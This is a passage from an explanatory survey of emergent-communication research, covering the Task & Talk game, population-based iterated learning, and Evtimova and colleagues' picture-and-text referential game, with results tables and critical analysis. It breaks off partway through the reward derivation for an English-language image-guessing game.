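A further restriction helped to produce this code. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), the questioner lost access to its task before the final guess. It had to work out from the dialogue which attributes to report and in which order, so its questions also had to record the task. X followed by Y could stand for "colour, then shape", and Y followed by X for the reverse. Three symbols make six ordered pairs of different questions, one for each task. Kottur and colleagues find it "somewhat unnatural" that the questioner should know its task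 while talking and forget it when guessing.

The tables also kept the answerer from applying its code to objects missing from its training, because the entry for a purple solid square has no effect on the entry for a purple dotted one. To test whether agents could do this, Kottur and colleagues replaced the tables with recurrent networks trained by REINFORCE and kept about a fifth of the objects out of training. They also let the questioner remember its task. They called the game Task & Talk and tried it with three combinations of vocabulary and memory.

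### Sixty-four symbols each: a codebook

In the first setting, both agents had 64 symbols. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies to identify the object, so the agents in effect shared a codebook with an entry for each object. For a red filled triangle, the answerer might reply either 14 and then 31, or 40 and then 1. The questioner then only had to pick out the two attributes in its task.

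One symbol per object would have been enough, but the game didn't reward the agents for using fewer symbols. Two replies from 64 symbols make 4,096 possible sequences, or 64 for every object, so the agents could use several sequences for the same object.

On objects the agents had never seen, the questioner got both attributes right in 25.6% of cases. That is still well above the 6.25% it would score by guessing values at random for the right two attributes, so the networks had learned some regularities beyond a codebook, which would have no entry for an unseen object.

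### Three questions and twelve answers

In the second setting, the questioner had three symbols, one for each attribute, and the answerer had twelve, one for each of the four possible values of each attribute. The answerer could have used its symbols like words, with one for "red", another for "square" and so on.

The vocabulary limit still left room for a complete codebook, since two replies from twelve symbols make 144 sequences and there were only 64 objects. The agents instead found a solution that Kottur and colleagues call set partitioning. The questioner used its first symbol to indicate which two attributes the task required, but not their order. X meant style and shape, Y meant colour and shape, and Z meant colour and style. Its second symbol followed no consistent pattern, since the first had already given the answerer all the information it needed. The answerer then gave each of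 the 16 possible pairs of values its own sequence of two replies.

Only the complete exchange has a meaning, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the task is colour and shape and the object is a purple square. The questioner sends Y, the answerer replies 5, the questioner sends any symbol, and the answerer replies 9. The sequence 5–9 after Y means "purple square". But 5–2 after Y might mean "green circle", so 5 does not mean "purple". And 5–9 after X might mean "dotted star".

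The answerer's memory allowed such shifting meanings, as it had in *Guess Who?*. The agents did better on unseen objects than they had in the first setting, but got both attributes right in only 38.5% of cases.

### An answerer without a memory

In the third setting, Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory after each round. The answerer received only the object and the current question, so it could not distinguish the first round from the second.

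The questioner learned to use X to ask about colour, Y for shape and Z for style, and the answerer had one set of replies for each. If the task was to find the shape and then the colour of a red filled square, the questioner sent Y and got 2, meaning "square", then sent X and got 4, meaning "red". The questioner often asked in the same order regardless of the order in the task, because it could rearrange the values at the end.

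The limits on memory and vocabulary explain why the agents ended up with this code. An answerer without a memory always gives the same reply to the same question about the same object, so repeating a question is useless and each task needs two different question symbols. Three symbols make three such combinations: X with Y, X with Z, and Y with Z. There are also three pairs of attributes, and no two can share a combination, because the 16 possible sequences of replies are only just enough for one pair. Each symbol therefore has to be used for two pairs of attributes.

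Suppose the questioner asks Y both when it needs shape and colour and when it needs shape and style. In the first case, distinguishing the shapes and colours takes all 16 sequences, so the reply to Y cannot vary with style. In the second case, the reply cannot vary with colour for the same reason. The answerer doesn't know which case it is in, so its reply can depend only on shape.

If each task has a fixed pair of questions and the agents succeed on all 64 objects, only one kind of code is possible. The agents still had to find it, but the researchers had ruled out the alternatives in advance. However, the agents trained on only some of the objects, so the answerer could reply inconsistently to the rest without losing any reward during training.

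The symbols were stable but not quite like words, because the meaning of a reply depended on the question. The reply 1 meant "blue" after X and "triangle" after Y. *A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication* avoids such minimal vocabularies because human languages have separate words for "red" and "triangle", and a phrase like "red red", in which the same word means first a colour and then a shape, would be hard to interpret. This is less of a problem in a dialogue, since the question shows how to interpret the answer.

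Kottur and colleagues traced when the symbols acquired their meanings. They counted an exchange such as Y–1–X–1 as settled once it occurred only for blue triangles. By about the twentieth pass of training, the questioner had a settled first question for five of the six tasks. For the sixth, style and then colour, this took until about the 170th pass, after which the agents quickly reached a perfect score. Most of the meanings settled within a span of 25 passes, during which accuracy rose from 40% to 80%.

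### Thirteen unseen objects

All three pairs of agents were perfect on the training objects. Only the unseen objects separated them:

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer's memory | Training objects: both attributes right | Unseen objects: both right | Unseen objects: at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
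| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

Averaged over the last two columns, the questioner's accuracy on single attributes is 53%, 63% and 85%. The gaps are smaller than for complete answers because one wrong attribute makes the whole answer wrong.

These percentages are based on very few objects. They correspond to 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, which would be 13 objects with six tasks each, so each object accounts for almost eight percentage points. A later paper on the same game gives the number of unseen objects as 12.

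The third setting provides even less evidence. Kottur and colleagues attribute most of the errors to wrong answers rather than wrong questions, and a memoryless answerer can give only three replies about each object, or 39 for all 13. Six wrong replies, two for each of two objects and one for each of two others, would produce exactly the scores in the table, and may account for the whole difference between 74.4% and a perfect score.

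Another problem, which Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, is that the researchers chose the unseen objects at random. If a purple filled square was missing from training, the agents had probably still met purple squares in other styles. Agents with one fixed sequence for "purple square" could then handle the new object without having any symbol for "purple". So set partitioning could in principle have scored close to 100%. The agents' 38.5% suggests that the answerer had not learned to disregard the third attribute, which is a different failing from the lack of separate symbols for colours and shapes.

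Results vary widely by chance from run to run. Liang, Chen and colleagues, including Kottur, ran the third setting ten times in *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020). On average, the agents got both attributes right for 45.6% of unseen cases, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points, and for only 88.5% of the training objects. With 64 symbols each and no memory for the answerer, the average for unseen cases was 22.6%. The small vocabulary was clearly better, but the original 74.4% looks like a lucky run. The best saved model from a re-implementation of the game, released as *Code for the Paper*, got 71 of 72 unseen cases right, presumably in the third setting.

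Liang and colleagues tested whether competition would help. They trained two pairs side by side, increased the penalty for failing when the other pair succeeded, and let each pair overhear the other's dialogue. The pair that first reached a perfect training score got 78.3% of unseen cases right. This figure is high partly because it is the winner's score. When two pairs trained without contact, the better one averaged 57.8%. The losers in the competition, whose training stopped when the winners finished, averaged 28.3%. Winners and losers together averaged about 53%, compared with 48% for the pairs without contact, so competition seems mainly to have widened the gap between winners and losers.

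### What counts as natural

Kottur and colleagues conclude that compositional language does not arise "naturally" in such games. The agents invented an effective code every time, but it became compositional only when the researchers tightly restricted how the agents could communicate. The team thought earlier reports of interpretable codes among agents had made the process look easier than it is.

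Suppose the answerer has four symbols, a memory, and the information that the task concerns colour and shape. It can match the 16 sequences of two replies to the 16 pairs of values in 16! ways, or about 21 trillion, all of which win every round. Only 2 × 4! × 4! = 1,152 of these codes, or about one in 18 billion, are compositional, meaning that one reply always gives the colour and the other the shape. Networks don't arrive at codes at random, so this fraction is not the probability of a compositional code. But all these codes earn the same reward, so any preference for compositional ones has to come from something other than the reward.

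In people, stable word meanings may come from the limits of memory. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, argue that human languages are a compromise between being expressive enough to distinguish many meanings and being simple enough to learn from limited exposure. A language with a separate name for everything would be expressive but too hard to learn. Neural networks usually have enough capacity to memorise such a list, so they are under little pressure to keep the language simple. People also alternate between speaking and listening, which the agents in most of these games never do.

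Experiments with people support the claim about memory. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) asked participants to memorise and recall meaningless sequences, then gave each person's recalled sequences to the next person to learn. The sequences gradually developed statistical patterns like those of language, although nobody was trying to communicate.

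If human languages owe their structure to such limits, imposing limits on artificial agents is not obviously cheating. This reply is compatible with Kottur and colleagues' result that success in the game is not enough by itself, but it is a reason to question the word "naturally", because natural languages did not develop from communicative success alone either.

However, the limits in the third setting have little in common with human ones. The answerer forgot what had just happened, which people in conversation generally don't, while its network was still large enough to store a reply for every object. Galke and colleagues have the opposite limit in mind, on how much a speaker can store over the long term. Choosing the vocabulary sizes also required knowing that the world had exactly three attributes with four values each. Cogswell and colleagues call the setting "extreme" for these reasons,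 and looked for a pressure that would not need to be tailored to the world.

### Passing the code to new agents

Human languages also last only if each generation learns them again. Researchers have imitated this with chains of people, a method called iterated learning. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* describes a 2008 experiment by Simon Kirby and colleagues that used 27 moving figures, one for each combination of three shapes, three colours and three patterns of motion. The first participant learned a random string of letters for each figure, then tried to reproduce the strings from memory. The next participant learned whatever the first had produced, and so on.

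In experiments like this, the languages become more compositional and easier to learn. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* explains this as a kind of selection in which a change to the language lasts only if later learners can pick it up. Learners who have seen only some of the strings can guess the others if the parts are regular, but they cannot guess an arbitrary name they haven't seen.

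Cogswell and colleagues added generations of agents to Task & Talk. They trained five questioners and five answerers and paired them at random, so all of them had to understand each other. At regular intervals they erased what one questioner and one answerer had learned and let them start again. Nobody taught the newcomers the existing code, but they earned rewards sooner if they happened to use symbols that their partners already understood. Replacing a member also disrupted the group less when the code was easier to learn.

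Cogswell and colleagues used a harder test than Kottur and colleagues had. They withheld every object with a certain pair of values, such as all the green dotted ones, rather than single objects. Agents that rely on a separate sequence for each pair have none for "green dotted". They also repeated each experiment 16 times with different starting points and different unseen objects.

In the best configuration, replacing agents raised the share of unseen cases with both attributes correct from 13% to 46%. Populations with replacement did better than single pairs and populations without replacement, whatever the vocabulary. Replacing the oldest agents or random ones gave similar results, and replacing the least successful usually did too.

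In one eighth-generation pair, the answerer's first reply gave the shape and its second reply gave the colour. It answered 0 and then 3 for every blue circle, whatever the style. The symbol 3 meant "triangle" as a first reply and "blue" as a second.

The agents seem to have learned such codes from each other. A recently reset answerer already had a fairly regular code after about 3,000 rounds of training, while an answerer that had trained for as long with a single partner did not. The reset answerer's code closely matched that of an older answerer, and both codes led to the same mistakes with green circles, purple circles and red triangles. This is good evidence of copying, because two agents that had each invented a code would be unlikely to make the same mistakes.

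These experiments also cast doubt on the importance of the answerer's memory. Cogswell and colleagues tested the combination that Kottur and colleagues had left out, 64 symbols without a memory. For single pairs, removing the memory made no difference at either vocabulary size. In populations, it helped slightly with a small vocabulary and hurt slightly with a large one. Most of the improvement in the original third setting therefore probably came from the smaller vocabulary.

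Later work supports the idea that compositional codes are easier for new agents to learn. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) found that new learners picked up more compositional codes more easily, even when their networks had a different design from those of the agents that invented the code. They also found that agents could describe new combinations without a compositional code if they had trained on enough different objects. In *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, Galke and Raviv (2024) report that a later re-analysis attributed part of the second finding to how Chaabouni and colleagues measured compositionality. They name periodic resetting as the most reliable way to obtain compositional codes from neural agents.

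Training agents over generations does not guarantee a compositional code. Even in Cogswell and colleagues' best configuration, the agents failed in more than half of the unseen cases. Their game also made every colour, shape and style equally common, whereas people talk about some things more often than others. De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, varied the frequency of meanings in a model of iterated learning. The language failed to pass from one generation to the next when they made certain parts of meanings, rather than certain whole meanings, more frequent.

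## A picture on one side and text on the other: the multi-modal, multi-step game of 2017 and 2018

In the games described so far, both agents worked with the same kind of information. The players of *Guess Who?* both had pictures of faces. In Task & Talk, the answerer received each object as a colour, a shape and a style, and the questioner had to report its findings in the same terms. *Emergent Language in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (Evtimova, Kiela and colleagues, 2017) gave the two agents different kinds of input. The sender sees a photograph of an animal, and the receiver has only written descriptions of every animal the photograph might show.

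Their motivating example resembles Harnad's zebra. A person who has only been told that a tiger is a "big cat with stripes" can pick one out in a picture without having seen one before. Agents that both look at pictures can't show this ability. Giving pictures to one agent and text to the other also blocks the shortcut that the two-symbol senders of 2016 found, because a receiver without pictures can't use a message like "the brighter one".

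Evtimova and colleagues also wanted a freer conversation. In Jorge and colleagues' game, the answerer could only reply yes or no, and the number of rounds was fixed. In Evtimova and colleagues' game, both agents send messages of the same form, and the receiver chooses when to stop and guess. In 2017 they described the result as an "internal language" closer to natural language than earlier codes. In the final version, *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (2018), they replaced "language" with "communication" in both that phrase and the title.

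### The parts of the game

Formally, the game is a list of five things, $G = \langle S, O, O_S, O_R, s^* \rangle$:

| Symbol | General meaning | In the animal game |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The messages that either agent can send | All strings of $d$ bits, $\{0,1\}^d$ |
| $O$ | The objects | Kinds of mammal |
| $O_S$ | The sender's views of the objects | Photographs, hundreds for each mammal |
| $O_R$ | The receiver's views of the objects | Written descriptions, one for each mammal |
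| $s^*$ | The scoring function | 1 if a photograph and a description belong to the same mammal, 0 otherwise |

In the standard version, $d$ is 32, which allows $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, different messages. Evtimova and colleagues compare such a message to a "bag of words", a record of which words a sentence contains, regardless of order. One bit could stand for "has stripes" and another for "has hooves", although the game doesn't require any bit to have a meaning by itself.

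In each round, the program picks a mammal at random and gives the sender one photograph of it. The receiver has all the descriptions but is not told which is right. The agents then exchange messages at most ten times, and the score is $s^*$ of the photograph and the description the receiver picks.

### One exchange, step by step

The sender combines the photograph with the receiver's last message in a layer of 256 units, whose values form a list $h_s$. From this it computes a probability for each bit $j$ of its own message:

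$$p(m_{s,j}=1) = \sigma(w_j \cdot h_s + b_j).$$

Here $w_j$ and $b_j$ are learned weights, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. During training, the sender draws each bit at random using that probability, like tossing a weighted coin (a Bernoulli variable). During testing, it sends the more likely value of each bit.

The sender has no memory of earlier exchanges, so in testing its response to a given photograph changes only when the receiver's reply changes. Evtimova and colleagues designed it this way so that the sender could not work through a series of messages "without consulting with the receiver".

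The receiver does need a memory. It is a recurrent network that updates a list of 64 numbers, $h_r$, after every message. It also converts each description $o$ into a list of the same length, $g(o)$, and compares the two:

$$p(o) = \frac{\exp(g(o)\cdot h_r)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(g(o')\cdot h_r)}.$$

These probabilities are the receiver's current belief about which description fits. The receiver also calculates a probability of stopping from its memory alone. If it stops, it picks the description with the highest probability. Otherwise it composes a reply from its memory and an average of the descriptions, weighted by its belief, so the reply can reflect which animals are still plausible. The agents also learn a fixed opening message, because the receiver needs something to send before it has heard anything.

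In this example with invented numbers, messages have two bits and there are three candidates: a tiger ("large cat with stripes"), a lion ("large tawny cat") and a zebra ("striped animal like a horse"). The photograph shows a tiger. The sender gets the opening message 00, computes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 that its first and second bits should be 1, and sends 10. The receiver then rates the tiger as slightly more likely than the other two, but it does not stop yet and replies 01. From this reply and the same photograph, the sender computes new probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and sends 11.

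| Sender's message | Belief in tiger | Belief in lion | Belief in zebra | Stop probability | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.3 | Replies 01 |
| 11 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.8 | Stops and picks the tiger |

One possible translation of this exchange is "a big cat", "does it have stripes?" and "yes", but it depends on the choice of candidates, and other readings of 01 would also fit.

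### What each agent learns from

Training minimises a sum of three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L = {} & -\log p(o_r^*) \\
& -\sum_t \Big[(R-B_s)\log p(m_s^t) + (R-B_r)\big(\log p(s^t)+\log p(m_r^t)\big)\Big] \\
& -\sum_t \Big[\lambda_s H(s^t) + \lambda_m\big(H(m_s^t)+H(m_r^t)\big)\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

Here, $o_r^*$ is the correct description, $m_s^t$ and $m_r^t$ are the two agents' messages in exchange $t$, and $s^t$ is the decision to stop or continue. Evtimova and colleagues print the first two parts without their minus signs, and agents that minimised them as printed would learn to fail. *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (Pitzer and Mihai, 2026), which adapts the game to sounds and images, restores the minus sign in the first part.

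The first line is the classification loss, which is small when the receiver gives the correct description a high probability. In the illustration it is $-\ln 0.86 \approx 0.15$, and it would have been $-\ln 0.52 \approx 0.65$ if the receiver had stopped after the first message. This term uses the correct answer directly. Backpropagation carries the error into the receiver's memory and its treatment of the descriptions, but can't pass through the randomly drawn bits to the sender.

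The second line is the policy gradient, or REINFORCE. The reward $R$ is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, so this line uses the correct answer only to check the guess. The sender learns about success only through this line, which also trains the receiver's replies and its decisions to stop.

$B_s$ and $B_r$ are baselines, the expected rewards that are subtracted from the actual reward. Two extra networks learn to predict them from the situation, so easy photographs get high baselines and an expected success changes the agents little. However, every message in the conversation gets the same reward, including any that made no difference.

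The third line does not use the correct answer. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a single bit, it is zero when the probability is 0 or 1 and peaks at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when the probability is one half. Because of the minus sign, uncertain choices lower the loss, which keeps the agents experimenting. The weights are small, 0.01 for messages and 0.08 for stopping. But if a bit has no effect on the guess, the entropy term is the only consistent influence on it, and its probability will tend to drift towards one half.

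The game has no penalty for long conversations, so a correct guess earns the same reward after ten exchanges as after one. Only the entropy term pushes the stop probability towards one half. If the probability stayed there throughout, conversations would last about two exchanges on average.

### Mammals, new mammals and insects

Evtimova and colleagues took 70 mammals from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that arranges words by meaning, and used its definitions as the descriptions. They collected photographs from Flickr and removed duplicates and any picture that an image classifier did not recognise as an animal. They used 60 of the mammals for training, with 550 photographs of each, and another 20 photographs of each for the test on familiar animals.

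The other ten mammals, with 100 photographs each, were left out of training. For a harder test, the researchers added ten kinds of insect, also with 100 photographs each, this time from ImageNet.

Both agents worked from preprocessed inputs. The sender received 512 numbers for each photograph from ResNet-34, a network already trained to classify pictures. The receiver's descriptions averaged only about nine words after very common ones such as "the" were removed. For each word, the receiver had a list of 100 numbers from GloVe, which gives similar lists to words that people use in similar contexts, and it averaged these lists over the description.

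The researchers mostly counted a round as a success if the receiver ranked the correct description in the top tenth of the candidates. They did this to compare the tests on equal terms and to avoid penalizing the agents too heavily for confusing similar animals, such as a kangaroo and a wallaby. In the tests with new mammals and insects, the candidates still included the 60 familiar descriptions, for a total of 70.

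| Test | Correct description among the top | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar mammals, new photographs | 1 of 60 | 1.7% | 86.0% |
| Familiar mammals, new photographs | 6 of 60 | 10% | 96.6% |
| Unseen mammals | 7 of 70 | 10% | Up to 45% |
| Insects, standard agents | 7 of 70 | 10% | 16.9% |
| Insects, receiver with attention | 7 of 70 | 10% | 27.4% |

#### Familiar animals

The results for familiar mammals are averages over six runs, which differed little. The reported variances correspond to standard deviations of less than one percentage point.

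These results give little evidence about whether the receiver used the meaning of the text, though. Each familiar mammal has one description, which is the same in every round. The receiver can therefore treat "large cat with stripes" as an arbitrary label for one class of photographs and ignore its similarity to the lion's description. Sixty random lists of numbers might well have produced scores almost as high. For these animals, the game amounts to sorting photographs into 60 labelled classes through a channel of bits, and the researchers conclude from the scores that the model is effective at "classifying images".

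#### An untrained sender

The agents might also score highly if the sender learned nothing. A sender with random weights still turns the photograph's numbers into bits, and similar photographs tend to produce similar bits. The receiver, which is shown the right answer after every training round, could learn which patterns of bits go with which description.

To check this, Evtimova and colleagues trained a pair in which only the receiver's weights could change. This pair learned, but its accuracy stayed well below that of a pair in which both agents learned. They conclude that the standard agents had developed a new code for the task.

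This is a good control for the sender's side of the code. It also shows that the pair can have some success without the sender adapting, since an accidental code can carry useful information if the receiver learns to interpret it. The control does not test the receiver's replies. To test those, the researchers could have fixed every reply to the opening message and measured how much worse the trained pair performed.

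#### Unseen mammals

The ten new mammals best test whether the agents connected pictures with text. The agents had seen neither the photographs nor the descriptions of these mammals, so the receiver could not have learned the descriptions as labels. With 32-bit messages, the receiver still ranked the correct description among its top seven in up to 45% of rounds, more than four times the chance rate.

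Similarity on both sides could produce this result. Suppose leopards were in training and jaguars were not. ResNet produces similar numbers for photographs of the two animals, so the sender's message for a jaguar will be close to its usual message for leopards. The receiver, using its memory of that message, then scores the leopard's description highly. The jaguar's description has a similar average because it uses related words, so the jaguar may also reach the top seven, even if the leopard comes first. This requires less than identifying a tiger from "big cat with stripes", where a person must combine two known features and settle on one animal.

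Much of the similarity also came from the pretrained networks. ResNet had already learned from people's labels which photographs belong together, and GloVe had learned from people's writing which words do. In the game, the agents learned to connect the two from 60 pairs of mammal and description. That is still an achievement, because nobody told them which messages to use. But there were only ten unseen mammals, so each one accounts for ten percentage points, and a different selection could have changed the result considerably.

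Evtimova and colleagues varied the width of the messages from 2 to 32 bits and found that wider messages improved accuracy on unseen mammals but hardly changed it on familiar ones. They suggest that a narrow channel forces the agents to adopt a code specialised for the training animals, while a wide one lets them break animals down into descriptions that apply more generally.

In Task & Talk, the smaller vocabulary had done better on unseen objects. The two results can be reconciled because the tests require different degrees of precision. Task & Talk required exact values for two attributes, so the agents needed regular symbols that they could recombine. In the animal game, getting close to the right description is often enough. A 32-bit message can preserve many small similarities between photographs, and these can help the agents match a new animal to its description even if no bit has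 a meaning of its own. The width result therefore supports a richer code, but not necessarily a compositional one.

#### Insects and attention

On insects, the standard agents did only slightly better than chance. Evtimova and colleagues then gave some agents attention, a way of weighting parts of the input according to the situation. A receiver with attention uses its memory of the conversation to weight each word in a description, instead of taking a plain average, so "wings" can count for more than an unfamiliar word such as "thorax".

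Attention in the receiver raised the score on insects from 16.9% to 27.4%. The researchers conjecture that it helps the agents concentrate on familiar aspects of unfamiliar things. The result is suggestive at best, because they appear to have trained one pair of agents for each design, and the gain of about ten points is equivalent to getting one more of the ten insects right.

They also tried attention in the sender, which then received separate numbers for each of 64 regions of the photograph. The receiver's last message determined how much each region counted. Attention should help if the replies worked like questions about parts of the animal, because a question about the tail could direct the sender to the tail. It brought no improvement on familiar mammals, but this is only weak evidence against such questions, since the agents had little room to improve from nearly 97%.

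### When the receiver stops

The paper's clearest pattern was that the agents tended to exchange more messages about mammals that were harder to recognise. To measure this difficulty, Evtimova and colleagues trained a separate image classifier and computed its F1 score for each mammal. The score is high when the classifier identifies most photographs of that mammal and seldom mistakes other animals for it. The correlation between a mammal's F1 score and the average length of conversations about it was −0.81. These averages ranged from roughly four to eight exchanges.

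The receiver learned when to stop by playing the game, using separate weights for that decision. It was not programmed to stop when it was confident, but on familiar mammals its uncertainty fell almost steadily during a conversation, and it tended to stop when the uncertainty levelled off. In one example, the photograph showed a wolf, and the probabilities of coyote, fox and dog shrank during the exchange. In a similar example, the initial candidates included a kangaroo, a wallaby, a coyote and a hare. The researchers could not find the same steady fall for unseen mammals, which they attribute to the difficulty of the test.

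People playing Twenty Questions also take longer over difficult objects, according to figures that Evtimova and colleagues obtained privately from Cohen and Lake, who wrote *Searching large hypothesis spaces by asking questions* (2016). The comparison is imperfect because the agents had no penalty for continuing. In the published experiment, players could win a bonus that started at 50 cents and fell by 5 cents with each question, so they had a reason to stop once another question was no longer worth 5 cents.

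The correlation shows that conversations run longer when the photograph is harder, but not what the extra messages contributed. Longer conversations ended in lower accuracy, but this is what one would expect if they concerned harder photographs, and it doesn't mean that the extra exchanges did harm. Measuring their value would require stopping the same conversations at different points and comparing the guesses. The receiver's falling uncertainty may be a sign that the extra messages helped, but a receiver could also become more confident simply because repeated similar messages push its memory further in the same direction.

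Difficulty was also measured for only one kind of network. The separate classifier used ResNet-50, a larger network from the same family as the one that supplied the sender's input, and the two probably confuse many of the same animals. The correlation might be different if difficulty were measured by how hard people find the animals to tell apart.

### Does the receiver ask more specific questions?

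Evtimova and colleagues expected the receiver's messages to become more specific, because questions about tusks or fins are no longer useful once it has established that the animal is a cat. They also expected the sender to become less certain, because the shape of a fin is harder to describe than whether an animal lives in water. To test this, they measured the entropy of both agents' messages during the conversation. The receiver's entropy fell and the sender's rose, and the researchers concluded that the receiver "gradually asks more specific questions".

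Cohen and Lake distinguish broad questions in human play, such as "Is it alive?", from specific ones about a single possibility, such as "Is it a frog?". They rate a question by its expected information gain, the average amount by which its answer reduces the player's uncertainty. Suppose eight animals are equally likely and four of them are cats. "Is it a cat?" is worth one bit, because either answer removes half of the animals. "Is it a tiger?" is worth only about 0.54 bits, because the answer is usually no, which removes just one animal. When only a tiger and a lion are left, "Is it a tiger?" is also worth one bit.

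People's preferences followed this measure fairly closely. Participants saw partly finished games and ranked six possible next questions for each. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.78 with the expected information gain, which fell to 0.37 when the model ignored the earlier answers. The researchers could calculate the expected gain because they knew what each question meant and how people would answer it for a thousand objects, but they had neither kind of information for the agents' bit strings.

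Entropy measures only how widely an agent spreads its probability over possible messages. In the tiger illustration, the receiver might use the reply 01 to ask about stripes. If its probability of sending 01 rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the entropy falls, but the question is no more specific. A receiver that always ended by sending 00, whatever the animal, would have very low entropy without asking anything.

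#### How much the entropy fell

Another problem is that the change was small. The receiver's entropy stayed between about 21.98 and 22.06 throughout the conversation, and a fall of 0.08 is less than half a percent of the total. If the researchers summed the entropies of the bits in nats, the unit used in the loss, the maximum for a 32-bit message is $32 \times \ln 2 \approx 22.18$. The receiver's bits were then almost as random as fair coin tosses from the beginning of the conversation to the end.

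The same figures give an upper limit on what the replies could convey while the agents were learning. The information in a message can't exceed the maximum entropy minus the entropy that remains once the receiver's state is known. At its lowest, this difference is $22.18 - 21.98 = 0.20$ nats, or about 0.3 bits. Choosing between two equally likely questions would take a full bit. In testing, each bit takes its likelier value, so the replies become definite, but the sender had learned to respond to replies that were mostly noise. One simple explanation is that the entropy term in the loss pushes bits that make little difference towards a probability of one half.

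The sender's messages were much less random. Their entropy rose from about 16.2 to 17.2, which means each message could carry roughly 7 to 9 bits of information. Six bits are enough to distinguish 60 mammals, so one message could in principle have identified the animal. Pitzer and Mihai found that in their version of the game, the first message was enough for high accuracy.

The rise in the sender's entropy may come from harder photographs rather than harder questions. Easy photographs lead to short conversations, so if the averages for later exchanges include only conversations that were still going on, they describe harder photographs. The sender may have been uncertain about those from the start.

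#### When replies had to matter

The best evidence that the agents used the dialogue comes from the narrowest channel, where 2-bit messages give the sender only four options. After one message, the receiver can produce at most four different rankings of the descriptions. The top six places in these rankings cover at most 24 of the 60 mammals, so a single exchange could not achieve more than 40% on the top-six measure. Yet Evtimova and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on familiar mammals with narrow messages. The agents must therefore have used at least two exchanges, and because the sender has no memory, the receiver must have varied its replies.

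That still does not show that the replies were questions. For every animal, the receiver could send 00, 01 and 10 in that order, and the sender could respond to them with the first, second and third parts of its description. The replies would then only indicate which part to send next. Removing the sender's memory does not prevent this, because the receiver can keep count.

A question should depend on what the receiver has already learned. One could test this by keeping the photograph and the exchange number fixed, changing only the receiver's belief, and checking whether the reply changes. One could then give the sender different replies with the same photographs and see which features its responses distinguish. For a later game, *Emergent Communication with Conversational Repair* (Nikolaus, 2024) took a step in this direction by correlating the receiver's replies with the sender's messages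 and with the candidate objects.

Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, are more cautious about multi-turn games than Evtimova and colleagues are. They say the animal game has several natural properties of conversation, including longer exchanges in harder rounds. But they warn that researchers do not know which turns in such games, "if any", are used to request more information.

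### One set of messages, perhaps two codes

The two agents choose their messages from the same set of bit strings, which Evtimova and colleagues compare to two people sharing a vocabulary, but they acknowledge that nothing prevents the agents from dividing the set between them. The string 1011 might mean "striped" when the sender produces it and "continue" when the receiver does, or only one of them might use it. In their game with sounds and images, Pitzer and Mihai found almost no correlation between the two agents' messages for the same class. Evtimova and colleagues suggest that larger groups whose members switch roles might develop a common code, and researchers later took up this idea in more symmetric games.

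The roles also remain unequal, since only the receiver can remember the conversation or end it. As Nikolaus points out, messages always arrive intact, so the agents have no reason to develop anything like "could you repeat that?".

The researchers also acknowledge that the form of the messages is a limit. A fixed-length bit string has no counterpart to word order or nested phrases, so syntax cannot develop however long the agents train. A code that only marks which words are present can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog." Descriptions of single animals seldom depend on such differences, so the game gave the agents little need for syntax.

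## Guessing photographs in English, 2017 to 2025: success, repetition and drift

A person who reads the bit strings from the animal game learns nothing about the animal. Das and colleagues had used the 64-object game mainly to check their method. They wanted agents that could one day describe photographs to people with impaired sight, so they had their agents play a guessing game in English about photographs.

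Das and colleagues gave two reasons for using words. People can read the agents' conversations and take over either role, and words keep the answerer from ignoring the questions and sending everything at once. They also thought that agents would struggle to discover a readable language from real photographs, and that there was no need to reinvent English.

Agents that start with English do not invent their vocabulary, but a strategy for using it can still emerge. They can learn which questions to ask, how much detail to give in an answer, and how to turn the answers into a guess. Later researchers questioned how much this strategy contributed to the agents' success, and whether the words kept their meanings while the agents developed it.

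### A reward for every exchange

Both agents get a one-sentence caption, such as "Two zebra are walking around their pen at the zoo", but only the answerer sees the photograph. In each of ten rounds, the questioner asks a question and the answerer replies. After each reply, the questioner predicts the list of numbers that VGG, the image classifier from the 2016 game, would compute from the hidden photograph. It does this without seeing any candidate photographs.

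Let $y$ be the true list and $\hat y_t$ the questioner's prediction after round $t$. Both agents receive the fall in squared distance between the two:

$$r_t = \lVert y-\hat y_{t-1}\rVert^2 - \lVert y-\hat y_t\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the squared distance is 10 when the questioner has only the caption, then 7, 7 and 5 after the first three rounds. The rewards are 3, 0 and 2, which add up to $10-5=5$. Each intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This is called a telescoping sum, and over the whole conversation it leaves

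$$\sum_{t=1}^{10} r_t = \lVert y-\hat y_0\rVert^2 - \lVert y-\hat y_{10}\rVert^2,$$

the total improvement on the guess from the caption.

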